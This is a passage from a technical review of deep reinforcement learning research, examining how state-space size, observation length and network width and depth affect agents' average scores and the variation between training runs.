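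If a state records only whether the attacker controls each node, a network of 10 nodes has 1,024 possible states and a network of 40 has about 1.1 trillion. But the agents trained on the larger networks scored higher. A transformer-based agent (one that processes the nodes as a set of separate items) averaged 93.8 when it trained and played on 10 nodes and 97.6 on 40. Most of this increase probably comes from the reward, because the attacker can still take over only one node per step, and one node is a tenth of the small network but only a fortieth of the large one. The number of possible actions also grew, from 20 to 80, so these results don't isolate the effect of state space size.

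The experiment is more informative about variation between episodes. The simulator either kept the same connections between nodes throughout training or generated new ones for every episode. The number of nodes, the observation length and the available actions were the same in both conditions. Agents with an ordinary neural network, which relies on each input always describing the same thing, learned well when the connections were fixed and poorly when they changed. Transformer-based agents did well in both conditions. Variation between episodes can therefore make a task much harder for one kind of neural network and hardly affect another.

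The evidence on spread between runs is less clear. Symes Thompson and colleagues write that the ordinary agents "displayed high variance in their performance" on changing networks of 10 nodes, but the bands around their learning curves, which extend from the worst to the best of three runs, are scarcely visible. Perhaps each run's scores rose and fell during training while the three runs stayed close to one another. If so, changing the network between episodes lowered the average without visibly widening the spread, as happens in the DeepSea calculation when nearly all runs fail. With three runs per setting, a less common failure could easily have gone unseen.

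The simulator drew a new "fixed" network at the start of each run, so three runs trained on three different networks. Any difference between the runs would therefore mix the effect of the seed with differences in task difficulty.

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) separates observations from states more cleanly, using much simpler tasks. In its small environments, an experimenter can change one source of difficulty at a time, such as the delay before a reward or the largest distance between two states. In one environment with eight states, the agent sees each state as an image of a polygon. Rajan and colleagues shifted, scaled, rotated or flipped these images at random, so the task still had eight states, but each could appear as many different images.

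The agents' average scores fell as Rajan and colleagues combined more of these changes. DQN's score fell more than those of Rainbow and A3C, an algorithm that trains several copies of the agent in parallel. Shifts lowered scores the most, which surprised the researchers because they used a type of network common in image recognition that should handle shifted images well. Shifts also had the most possible values, and DQN's average score rose when the researchers allowed fewer of them. The number of different observations an agent must learn to recognise can therefore matter even if the number of states does not change.

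### More numbers in the observation

Rajan and colleagues also tested irrelevant dimensions in an environment where the agent moves an object towards a target point and is rewarded for how much closer the object gets. They kept two dimensions relevant to the reward and added others that had no effect on it. The scores of DDPG agents fell as the number of irrelevant dimensions rose. Each extra dimension adds a number to both the observation and the action, so the agent has more to control as well as more to observe, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also provides little evidence about whether the agents became less alike.

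Adding numbers to the observation can also make a task easier. In *SoK*, which is mainly a survey of security papers, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) retrained an existing agent for web-security testing. The original observation had 47 numbers, some of which each stood for several different situations, so the agent could not tell those situations apart. Giving each situation its own number lengthened the observation to 53. They trained 20 agents with each version, and the average success rate rose from 75.2% (95% confidence interval 59.4 to 90.9) to 85.3% (76.7 to 94.0).

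The two intervals overlap, and with this much variation the 10-point difference between the averages could well be due to chance. The narrower interval is stronger evidence of an effect. Both groups had 20 runs, so the widths of the intervals reflect the spread between runs, and they imply standard deviations of roughly 34 and 18 percentage points, a ratio of about 1.8. If the true spreads were equal and the scores normally distributed, the ratio would exceed 1.6 in only about 5% of comparisons between groups of this size. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the normal distribution fits them imperfectly, but the longer observation probably did make the agents more consistent.

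This probably happened because the task stayed the same and the agent saw more of it. When several situations look identical, the agent has to choose the same action in all of them, like the robot that sees a door without knowing where in the maze it is. The result is consistent with the findings on irrelevant numbers, and it shows that the length of the observation is a poor measure of how hard a task is.

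Ota, Oiki and colleagues (2020), in *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, lengthened the observation without giving the agent new information. They trained an additional network to predict the next observation and passed its internal values to the agent together with the original observation. On a simulated walking task with a two-legged figure, the observation grew from 17 numbers to 257. They tested the method with SAC, TD3 and PPO on five tasks, using five seeds per combination. The average score was higher in 13 of the 15 combinations. For SAC, it rose from 3,402 to 5,237 on the walking task and from 6,093 to 9,561 on a task with a human-like figure.

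The results depended heavily on how the added numbers were produced. When Ota and colleagues dropped the prediction task and trained the same structure only on rewards, the scores were much lower. A related method that compressed the observation to a third of its length also did badly, scoring 667 on the walking task. On the human-like figure, the extra numbers lowered TD3's score from 345 to 121, though TD3 had barely learned that task without them.

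Ota and colleagues focus on the average and show the spread only as shaded bands around the learning curves. They also enlarged the agent's networks, which explains only part of the gain. An ordinary SAC agent with as many weights as theirs improved but did not catch up.

### More users and more actions

The wireless experiment comes closest to measuring how the spread between runs changes with the size of a task. After their tabular experiments, Iradukunda and colleagues trained agents with neural networks for three users and for five, using ten seeds for most methods. The observation grows from three numbers to five, but the number of possible actions also grows, from $4^3 = 64$ to $4^5 = 1{,}024$, because the agent gives each user 0, 1, 2 or 3 watts. The hidden layers of the DQN networks and the length of training stayed the same.

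The problem is also unusual because the channels change at random, whatever the agent does. An action affects only the immediate reward, so the agent has no need to look ahead, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. DQN nevertheless estimates future rewards by bootstrapping. For comparison, Iradukunda and colleagues trained a network that predicts only the immediate reward. In a second set of experiments, where the users' signals interfere with one another, they added two methods that choose each user's power separately, so that no single network has to score every combination of power levels. The table gives average throughput and the standard deviation between runs.

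| | Three users | Five users |
|---|---|---|
| **Without interference** | | |
| DQN | 2.72 ± 0.94 | 3.66 ± 0.98 |
| DQN with two standard improvements | 3.27 ± 0.55 | 4.45 ± 0.95 |
| Network that predicts only the immediate reward | 4.01 ± 0.02 | 6.69 ± 0.02 |
| **With interference** | | |
| DQN | 1.35 ± 0.13 | 1.35 ± 0.07 |
| A separate DQN for each user | 1.30 ± 0.12 | 1.37 ± 0.11 |
| One graph-based network shared by all users | 1.48 ± 0.18 | 1.60 ± 0.34 |
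| Network that predicts only the immediate reward | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 2.02 ± 0.00 |

The spread shows no consistent trend. Without interference, it hardly changed for plain DQN and grew for the improved version. With interference, it halved for plain DQN and doubled for the graph-based network. With ten runs per group, one standard deviation must be about twice the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of the changes for the three kinds of DQN agent or the graph-based network quite reaches that ratio. Iradukunda and colleagues also report the three-user DQN result with interference a second time, as 1.27 ± 0.19 instead of 1.35 ± 0.13, which gives an idea of how much a standard deviation from ten runs can vary.

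The choice of algorithm affected the variation between runs much more clearly than the number of users did. On the same task, the DQN agents' standard deviation was dozens of times that of the networks that predict only the immediate reward. With three users, it was also about 24 times that of the table-based agents, although the two averages did not differ significantly. Iradukunda and colleagues describe this ratio of standard deviations as a 25-fold difference in variance, but the variances differ by a factor of 584. They attribute the spread to the combination of a neural network, bootstrapping and learning from old experience. The comparison supports this explanation, since runs varied much less without the network or without the bootstrapping.

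With five users, plain DQN did no better on average than choosing power levels at random, which scored 3.71. Training three agents for four times as long raised the average only to 3.94, while giving every user a constant 2 watts scored 5.12. The failed agents' scores varied widely because each agent had settled on a different poor way of dividing the power, and the task gives partial credit. In the DeepSea calculation, by contrast, all failed runs score the same. With partial credit, scores can therefore vary widely on either side of the point where learning starts to fail.

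Training rewards, however, varied much more with five users than with three. In a separate comparison of four exploration schedules, with five seeds each, the standard deviation of the reward over the last 30 training episodes rose from about 19 to between 54 and 62, while the average reward rose by only about half. These rewards reflect the agents' random exploratory actions and include a penalty for using power, so they do not measure the throughput of the finished agents. Whether the spread appears to grow therefore depends on the measure, since it roughly tripled in training rewards but did not change in the throughput of plain DQN.

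Iradukunda and colleagues report that the exploration schedule made no significant difference with three users ($p = 0.96$) but did with five ($p = 0.002$), which they attribute to the larger number of actions to try. The evidence for an effect with five users is weak. The average rewards for the four schedules, from the slowest reduction in exploration to the fastest, were 304, 278, 287 and 294, which shows no clear trend. The differences are also small compared with the standard deviations of 54 to 62. Twenty run averages could hardly give such a low $p$-value, so the test probably counted the episodes within each run as independent results.

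### Learning from fixed data

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded experience does not explore, so a larger state space can't make it miss a reward by bad luck while gathering data. *Beyond Success Rates* compares four algorithms that learn this way in a medium and a large maze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal. With their best settings, the algorithms reached the goal in 70% to 84% of attempts in the medium maze and 17% to 55% in the large one.

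The study scores each configuration by averaging the middle three of its five seeds, which leaves out the best and the worst. The fall in success therefore shows that the larger maze made the agents perform worse, but not whether it made results vary more between seeds.

The study's design also limits how much the seeds can differ. Training had four phases, and after each of the first three, every run continued from one shared checkpoint, taken from a typical run of the best configuration. From then on, the five seeds of a configuration differed only in which data they sampled and which goals the algorithm assigned to those samples. Fully separate runs would probably have differed more. The data for each maze is also fixed, so the seeds do not capture the variation that would come from recording it again.

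### A missing experiment

Very few studies change only the size of the state space and measure how far the runs spread. None of the experiments above does both with enough runs to be conclusive. The cyber-defence networks changed the reward and the number of actions along with the number of nodes. The wireless experiment also changed the number of actions, and the Atari games differ in almost everything but the size of the image. The irrelevant dimensions in *MDP Playground* affected actions as well as observations. The table-based wireless agents come closest, since only the number of states changed, but they had three seeds for each size and no neural network.

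The gap is harder to close with existing results because they come from small numbers of runs. With five runs in each group, one standard deviation has to be about three times the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With three runs, it has to be about six times. With a hundred runs, a difference of about 20% would be enough. These figures assume that scores are normally distributed, which is often not true in reinforcement learning, so the real requirements may be higher.

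The experiment would only need to add states to a task while keeping the actions, rewards, observation length and distance to the reward the same, and to include sizes on both sides of the point where runs begin to fail. A complete DQN run in one of *MDP Playground*'s small environments took Rajan and colleagues about 35 seconds on one laptop core, so 100 runs at each of five sizes would take about five hours.

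## What happens when the network grows

A task with more states usually needs a larger network. A network with few weights has to treat many states alike, which does more harm when those states need different actions. In supervised learning, enlarging the network is the standard response and generally works if there is enough data. Some language and image models have hundreds of layers.

Reinforcement-learning networks have mostly stayed small. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual depth at two to five layers for agents that observe a list of numbers. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 200,000 to 500,000 weights as the standard size for robot-control agents that reuse old experience. Researchers keep networks small because larger ones have often learned less. In *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), average success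 fell from 46% to 6% as a value network grew with its design otherwise unchanged.

Making a value network larger can hurt in deep reinforcement learning because the network's own estimates shape both its training targets and the data it learns from. If a larger network reacts differently to each update, that difference affects everything it learns afterwards.

### The deadly triad in two states

The earlier example of states A and B, in which a single weight $w$ sets both values, goes back to a 1997 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The estimate for A is $w$ and the estimate for B is $2w$. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. When the agent steps from A to B, the target for A is $\gamma \cdot 2w$, and the update changes the weight by

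$$\Delta w = \eta\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

If $\gamma$ is above one half, the bracket is positive and every update moves a nonzero $w$ further from zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. A weight that starts at 0.5 reaches about 1,100 after 100 updates.

Updates to B change $w$ in the opposite direction. Suppose that each step in B ends the episode with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent in B. The average target for B is then $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 2w = 1.62w$, which is $0.38w$ below the current estimate. B's estimate changes by 2 when $w$ changes by 1, so the update to $w$ is $2 \times (-0.38w)$, or $-0.76w$, times the learning rate. An update to A adds $0.8w$ times the learning rate.

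The outcome depends on how often training uses each state. The agent spends an average of ten steps in B for each step in A. If it learns from every step as it happens, the pull towards zero is $7.6w$ and the push away from zero is only $0.8w$, so the weight settles at zero. If training samples A and B equally often, the push slightly exceeds the pull and the weight grows without limit.

Off-policy learning means learning about a policy from experience in different proportions than that policy would produce. DQN does this whenever it samples old games from its replay buffer. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, use the name "deadly triad" for the combination of off-policy learning, bootstrapping and function approximation (estimating values with shared weights instead of a table). Removing any one of the three makes the example stable.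 With a table, an update to A leaves B unchanged. Without bootstrapping, the target for A is the return the agent actually received, which is zero. Learning on-policy restores the pull from B.

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, added a second adjustable weight to the example. The estimates rose sharply at first, then fell and settled at the correct values. This suggested that extra flexibility might help in general, since a large network can treat states more separately and so behave more like a table. They predicted that larger networks would diverge less.

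### Soft divergence in Atari games

To test the prediction, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with four network sizes. The largest had eight times as many units in every hidden layer as the smallest. They combined the sizes with four ways of computing targets, three return lengths (1, 3 or 10 real rewards before the bootstrapped estimate) and seven ways of sampling the replay buffer. They ran each of the 336 resulting settings three times on each of 57 games, about 57,000 runs in all.

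The experiment limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Van Hasselt and colleagues called estimates above 100 "soft divergence". Soft divergence was common, but no run's estimates grew indefinitely. Many estimates climbed past a million and later fell back below 100, as in the example with the second weight.

The prediction about size was wrong. With plain Q-learning, 53% of runs soft-diverged with small networks and 67% with larger ones. Each percentage is based on about 3,600 runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed near 10% at every size. Plain Q-learning in this experiment also lacked DQN's frozen copy of the network, so the increase was measured in an algorithm with fewer safeguards than most researchers would use.

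Other choices affected soft divergence far more than network size did. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step and in 21% when it bootstrapped after ten steps. Sampling transitions with large errors more often, which makes learning more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.

Even so, the larger networks scored higher. Settings with soft divergence generally scored worse, but the best results came from the two largest sizes. The best single setting combined the second-largest network with ten-step returns and plain Q-learning, the update rule that soft-diverged most often. Inflated estimates don't change which action an agent picks if they still rank the actions correctly. An agent that values two actions at 1,000 and 990 makes the same choice as one that values them correctly at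 50 and 40.

Soft divergence doesn't measure the spread between seeds. The rates also combine many games and settings, so they don't show whether seeds of a single setting were more likely to give different results when the network was larger.

### PPO with a larger policy network

The best-known case of a larger network ruining an agent's performance involves PPO. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) enlarged a network's two hidden layers from 64 units each, written (64, 64), to 400 and 300 units, without changing any other setting. They did this separately for the policy and value networks, on Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). Each entry below is the average of five runs after 2 million steps, with its standard error. TRPO and ACKTR are algorithms closely related to PPO.

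| Network enlarged | Hopper, (64, 64) | Hopper, (400, 300) | HalfCheetah, (64, 64) | HalfCheetah, (400, 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, policy | 2,790 ± 62 | 61 ± 33 | 2,201 ± 323 | −1,180 ± 444 |
| PPO, value | 2,790 ± 62 | 2,704 ± 37 | 2,201 ± 323 | 1,523 ± 297 |
| TRPO, policy | 2,674 ± 227 | 2,980 ± 35 | 1,939 ± 140 | 1,791 ± 224 |
| ACKTR, policy | 1,608 ± 66 | 2,577 ± 529 | 2,691 ± 231 | 2,653 ± 408 |
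| ACKTR, value | 1,930 ± 185 | 152 ± 47 | 3,018 ± 386 | 518 ± 632 |

PPO failed with the larger policy network but still learned with the larger value network, while ACKTR did the opposite. TRPO did not clearly change in any of the three implementations that Henderson and colleagues tested. Five runs are few, and the same paper shows how far two averages of five runs can differ by chance, but a fall from 2,790 to 61 is far too large to be chance.

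PPO probably failed because its updates were too large. Henderson and colleagues compared the policy before and after each update using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. On average, it was 33.5 times as high with the larger network. PPO discourages large changes but does not prevent them. Once an action's probability has changed by about 20%, changing it further no longer improves the training objective, but updates to the network's shared weights can still change it. TRPO probably avoided this failure because it explicitly limits the KL divergence of each update.

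Width could matter because common optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes, move every weight by a roughly similar amount. A unit that adds up 400 inputs can therefore change its output about six times as much in one step as a unit that adds up 64. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a larger network needs a different learning rate or a tighter limit on updates, so the collapse may be due more to settings chosen for small networks than to size.

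A wider PPO network can do well when other settings change with it. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes PPO agents trained on eight simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. One version had two hidden layers of 64 units. The other had two layers of 128 units, a lower learning rate and two other adjusted settings, and it did better on five of the eight tasks. The average score rose from 1,855 to 1,953 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 1,100 to 2,370 on Humanoid, a simulated human figure. Because several settings changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra units.

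The benefits of width can also level off. *RN-D* (2026) widened only the policy network of a PPO agent, from 64 to 512 units. Wider networks learned faster on Humanoid, but the widest ended with about the same performance as the others or slightly worse.

### Gradients that fade with depth

Adding layers causes a different problem from widening them. A network learns by sending an error signal, the gradient, backwards from its output. The gradient that reaches an early layer is a product with one factor for each later layer:

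$$g_\ell = F_{\ell+1}\,F_{\ell+2}\cdots F_L\;g_L$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the gradient that reaches layer $\ell$, $g_L$ is the gradient at the last layer, and $F_k$ describes how strongly the output of layer $k$ responds to the layer before it. If every factor shrank the gradient to 70% of its size, 24% would remain after four layers and 0.3% after 16, so early layers would barely learn.

Standard designs largely overcome the same difficulty in supervised learning. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied why it returns in reinforcement learning. They began with an ordinary image classifier, which learned well at every depth and width they tried. They then shuffled the labels at intervals during training, so the network repeatedly had to learn new answers. Shallow networks partly recovered after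 each shuffle, but deep ones collapsed, and gradients shrank as networks became deeper and wider. The images never changed, so changing targets were enough to cause the failure.

The same pattern appeared in two Atari games with PQN, a variant of Q-learning that has neither a replay buffer nor a frozen copy of the network. Only shallow networks scored well. In deeper ones, more units had an output close to zero whatever the input. The usual type of unit passes no gradient back in that state, so it may never recover. The networks' internal descriptions of the game also lost rank, meaning they varied in fewer independent ways and the network could distinguish fewer situations. Large networks can therefore fail even without a replay buffer.

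To prevent the collapse, Creus Castanyer and colleagues added skip connections that carry the features extracted from the image directly to every later layer, giving gradients a short path back. They also replaced the usual optimiser, which scales each weight's change separately, with Kron, which accounts for how weights act together. Either change alone prevented the collapse in deeper networks. With both, PQN scored higher than the original version in 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 83%, over three seeds per game. PPO with the same changes improved in 84% of games, with a median gain of 31%.

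These percentages compare agents with and without the remedies, not large networks with small ones. The tests at different network sizes are more relevant to scaling, and in those the remedies also let larger networks keep learning. The alternatives that Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried did not work consistently, which suggests that these particular changes matter, though skip connections and a new optimiser may help for reasons other than stronger gradients. Three seeds are enough to detect a large gain across 57 games, but too few to measure reliably how much agents trained on the same game differ.

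Researchers often say a network has lost plasticity when it has become worse at learning new things. Fading gradients, silent units and loss of rank are signs of this, and *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) presents a theory linking them to changing data and targets. But loss of plasticity does not explain every failure. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on three control tasks with varying amounts of noise in the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks. In the most difficult noisy settings, however, the main cause of failure was instability in the temporal-difference updates, the problem that the two-state example illustrates.

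### One oversized layer

A network that plays from images has an encoder, which turns the image into a grid of features, followed by dense layers, which turn the features into action values. Every unit in a dense layer connects to every input. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute most of the harm from scaling to the connection between the encoder and the dense layers.

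Sokar and Castro enlarged a Rainbow agent for Atari games in two ways. One version made every layer four times as wide, and the other added the same number of weights to the first dense layer alone. Both lost about the same amount of performance. Silent units were common in the dense layers and rare in the encoder. When Sokar and Castro kept the oversized dense layer but used a deeper encoder, which processed the features further, the score rose sharply.

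Sokar and Castro's remedy is global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. If the encoder produces 32 features at each of 11 by 11 positions and the first dense layer has 512 units, the connection between them has about 2 million weights without pooling and 16,384 with it. Rainbow agents with pooling improved as the dense layer grew up to eight times wider, and they scored higher than agents with several more complicated remedies. Pooling also kept performance strong in deeper networks.

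The result shows that performance depends heavily on where the extra weights go. It does not show that a dense layer of any size can learn well, because pooling removes most of the weights that the enlargement added. The finding may not carry over to agents that observe a list of numbers, because their networks have no boundary between encoder and dense layers.

Dong and colleagues found another specific weak point in transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. A transformer divides its input into items, here the individual numbers that describe the state and action, and computes attention weights that determine how much each item draws on each of the others. As the value network grew, its attention concentrated on a handful of items and ignored the rest. Dong and colleagues added a term to the training objective that keeps attention spread out, measured by its entropy:

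$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of item $i$'s attention that goes to item $j$. The entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one item and highest when every item gets an equal share. With this control, performance rose by up to 43% from the smallest to the largest network, while earlier methods got worse as they grew. The agents learned 25 tasks from fixed recordings and gathered no data of their own, so poor exploration can't explain why the networks without this control failed.

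### Larger networks for larger robots

Kim and colleagues argue that errors in the value network, or critic, build up faster when observations and actions have more dimensions and when the network is larger. A robot with many joints needs more updates to learn accurate values. Each update uses targets that contain the critic's own errors, and the critic may overestimate the values of actions the agent has never tried.

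Their algorithm, FlashSAC, modifies SAC by using a larger network, with 2.5 million weights in six layers. It updates this network only twice for every 1,024 new steps of experience, so errors have fewer chances to feed back. It also limits the size of the weights, the network's internal signals and the gradients. For example, after every update it rescales each unit's weights to a fixed overall length. When Kim and colleagues added the design components one at a time to an ordinary network on four robot tasks, training became steadily more stable by their measures, and scores improved.

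FlashSAC performed about as well as PPO on simple grippers and four-legged robots, and much better on robotic hands and humanoid robots, which have more joints and sensors. This fits the argument and shows that a large critic can work on high-dimensional robots with this design. It doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions, because a robotic hand differs from a gripper in many other ways, and FlashSAC also differs from PPO in how it explores and what data it reuses.

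Enlarging a critic without such limits has given mixed results. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), adding weights to TD3 and several variants did not consistently raise their scores on Humanoid.

Evidence suggests that small critics also cause problems. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) describes an experiment that separates a network's ability to fit targets from the quality of those targets, by training a second, passive critic on the main critic's targets without letting it influence them. Widening the passive critic reduced its error on held-out data, but widening the main critic reduced that error much more. A small critic therefore seems to overfit largely because it produces poor targets, which a larger critic can correct. Larger critics could also learn from larger batches of experience per update.

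### Networks with a thousand layers

Wang and colleagues trained much deeper networks using an algorithm called contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to reach a given goal, such as a point in a maze. Given a state and an action, the critic learns to pick out a state that came later in the same episode from a set whose other states come from other episodes. The correct answer is recorded in the data, so it doesn't change when the network does, as a target computed from the critic's own estimates would. The mix of episodes still changes as the policy improves.

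Researchers increased the depth of both the policy and the critic from 4 layers to 64 in ten simulated tasks. They scored the agent by the number of steps, out of 1,000, that it spent near its goal.

| Task | Numbers in the observation | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 17 | 308 ± 33 | 762 ± 30 |
| Ant Big Maze | 29 | 61 ± 20 | 441 ± 25 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 29 | 215 ± 8 | 387 ± 21 |
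| Humanoid | 268 | 12.6 ± 1.3 | 649 ± 19 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 268 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 59 ± 21 |

Wang and colleagues note that the relative gains were greatest where the observation was longest. This is partly because the small networks did so badly on those tasks. On Humanoid Big Maze, the score rose about a thousandfold but reached only 59 out of 1,000, a smaller gain in steps than on the robot arm. The three groups of tasks also differ in the body the agent controls, so observation length may not be the cause.

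Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. On Humanoid, agents with 4-layer networks fell or threw themselves towards the goal, while agents with 16-layer networks walked to it. In a maze with a wall in the way, performance was still improving at 1,024 layers, although the policy network had to stay at 512 because deeper versions became unstable at the start of training.

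To find out why depth helped, Wang and colleagues let one agent collect experience while a deep network and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helped the agent both find useful experience and learn from it, and neither benefit was enough alone.

The network's design mattered as much as its depth. Removing layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, made deep networks much worse, and so did replacing the smooth activation function with the more common one, whose units can get stuck outputting zero. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists layer normalisation and residual connections, a form of skip connection, as the main components that stabilise large networks in this field. However, Creus Castanyer and colleagues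 found that SimBa, which has both, still got worse as it grew until they changed the optimiser.

The effect of depth also depended on the algorithm. In the same tasks, SAC and TD3 performed no better or got worse with more than four layers. Contrastive agents trained on fixed datasets mostly did not benefit from depth either. Bootstrapping plausibly explains why SAC and TD3 did not benefit from more layers, but FlashSAC shows that a bootstrapped critic can use a fairly large network if its design limits bootstrapping errors.

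Deeper networks also take longer to train. Training on Humanoid took about 11 hours with 64 layers and 1.5 hours with 4. For some tasks, changing what the agent learns may give the same result in less time. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), the critic evaluates sequences of three actions instead of single actions. On Ant Hardest Maze, a two-layer network trained this way did about as well as an ordinary contrastive agent with 16 layers.

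### Network size and the spread between runs

Whether a larger network helps or hurts depends on the algorithm, the design and the settings. Much less is known about whether a larger network makes runs more alike. Most of these studies compare averages, and some use summaries that leave out the extremes. Sokar and Castro, for example, report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results.

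The standard errors in the tables of Henderson and colleagues all come from five runs, so the ratio of two standard errors is also the ratio of the standard deviations. The tables compare the (64, 64) and (400, 300) networks in 30 combinations of algorithm, implementation, task and enlarged network. As noted earlier, with five runs per group, one standard deviation has to be about three times the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Five of the 30 combinations had a ratio above three. The larger network had the narrower spread in three of them and the wider in two, so there is no sign of a consistent effect.

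Some of those changes reflect how well the runs learned. ACKTR's value network on Hopper is one of the five, and its spread narrowed because almost every run with the larger network did badly. PPO's standard error on Hopper also fell, from 62 to 33, as its average collapsed. When ACKTR had a larger policy network on Hopper, the average rose by 60% and the spread grew eightfold, perhaps because some runs learned much better than before and others did not.

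*Policy as Data* gives standard deviations over ten seeds, which are somewhat more reliable, though its two versions of PPO differ in more than width. On Ant, the standard deviation was 519 for the small network and 372 for the wider one with adjusted settings, a difference that could easily be due to chance with ten runs. On Humanoid, the standard deviation rose from 388 to 976, but the average roughly doubled, so the spread relative to the average changed little.

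The wider spread on Humanoid makes sense if a larger network turns a task that nearly every run fails into one that some runs solve. The DeepSea calculation showed the same pattern for the training budget, with the widest spread near the limit of what agents can solve. The table from Wang and colleagues is also consistent with this. On Humanoid Big Maze, the figure after the ± sign grew from 0.04 to 21 as the average moved away from zero, while on Arm Push Easy, where the small network already had some success, it stayed at about 30. The ± figures are unlabeled, so they may be standard deviations or standard errors.

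*Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) reports 100 runs at each of three network sizes, all on the same 256,000 training samples but each with a new random initialisation. As the networks grew, the typical result moved closer to a reference solution, and the share of runs that fell short of it by more than a given margin dropped sharply. But the largest network had only two hidden layers of five units. The training data was also fixed and the method did not bootstrap, so the feedback that makes value networks unstable could not arise. The experiment shows that a larger network can make bad runs rarer when the learning problem does not change during training. Testing whether this also holds when the targets move would take a comparable set of runs with DQN or SAC, with 100 seeds at each of several network sizes.

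## Whether the spread between runs can be reduced

Researchers disagree about how much of the spread between runs they can remove. Some think it is inherent in agents that gather their own data, because small accidents early in training grow into large differences. Henderson and colleagues, for example, refer to "variance intrinsic to the methods". Others attribute much of it to faults in networks and update rules, which engineers can repair just as they have found designs that let larger networks learn. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) took the second view in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, after cutting the average standard deviation of one agent's scores by a factor of more than three.

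### How small accidents grow

Besides the GPU test described earlier, Nagarajan and colleagues varied other sources of randomness one at a time in DQN agents on Breakout, with five runs for each. The standard deviation of the final scores was 44% of the mean when only the initial weights differed, 17% when only the exploratory actions differed, and 7% when only the samples from the replay buffer differed. Five runs are too few to rank the sources reliably. But in every group the agents scored about the same early on and their scores diverged as training continued, as one would expect if differences in experience compound.

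Runs can differ widely even without a neural network. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 30 agents learned a simple maze with a table, and the best and worst performed very differently. A network can widen the spread a great deal, though, as the comparison of DQN with table-based agents in the wireless experiment showed.

Theory also suggests that making runs agree exactly takes far more data. In the usual definition, which *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises, an algorithm is $\rho$-replicable if two runs that share their internal random numbers produce the same policy with probability at least $1-\rho$. The runs still draw separate samples from the environment. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a deterministic algorithm of this kind needs at least on the order of

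$$\frac{N^3}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2\,\rho^2}$$

samples, where $N$ is the number of pairs of states and actions. The bound for merely finding a good policy grows in proportion to $N$. For a robot with 100 positions and four moves, $N$ is 400, and asking for the same policy nine times out of ten ($\rho = 0.1$) multiplies the number of samples by about 16 million. The price rises steeply with the size of the state space, but it is the price of identical policies. Two different policies can earn the same score, so the spread in scores could be small at a much lower cost.

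Runs can diverge even when they learn from the same data, so separate experience can't be the whole explanation either. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), which describes agents that learn a model of their environment, five of eight runs with identical code collapsed during training. None of the same eight seeds collapsed on another task, Reacher. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics processor but not on another.

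### Runs that fail early

Bjorck and colleagues studied DrQ-v2, a descendant of DDPG that learns to control simulated bodies from images. They chose the five Control Suite tasks on which its scores had varied most relative to the average, and trained 40 agents on each for 1,000 episodes. On the task of making a two-legged figure walk, the average score was 769, with a standard deviation of 350. Most agents had similar scores, but several had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of those never recovered. These failed runs accounted for most of the spread on that task.

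*Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, suggested that poor initial weights or unlucky early actions could trap an agent in a bad strategy. If this explained the spread between runs, two agents with the same initial weights and early actions should tend to succeed or fail together. Bjorck and colleagues trained ten such pairs on each of five tasks, with all later randomness independent, and found that the correlation between the scores within a pair was close to zero. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a weak correlation on any one task, but the result was similar on all five.

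This is compatible with the 44% spread that Nagarajan and colleagues found when only the initial weights differed. Almost any change makes runs diverge, including a change of weights, but runs from the same weights diverge too, so there is little sign that some initial weights are good and others bad.

Bjorck and colleagues also ruled out three other suspects:

- **Tasks that demand a very precise policy.** They replaced a growing share of a trained agent's actions with random ones, and its score fell gradually instead of collapsing.
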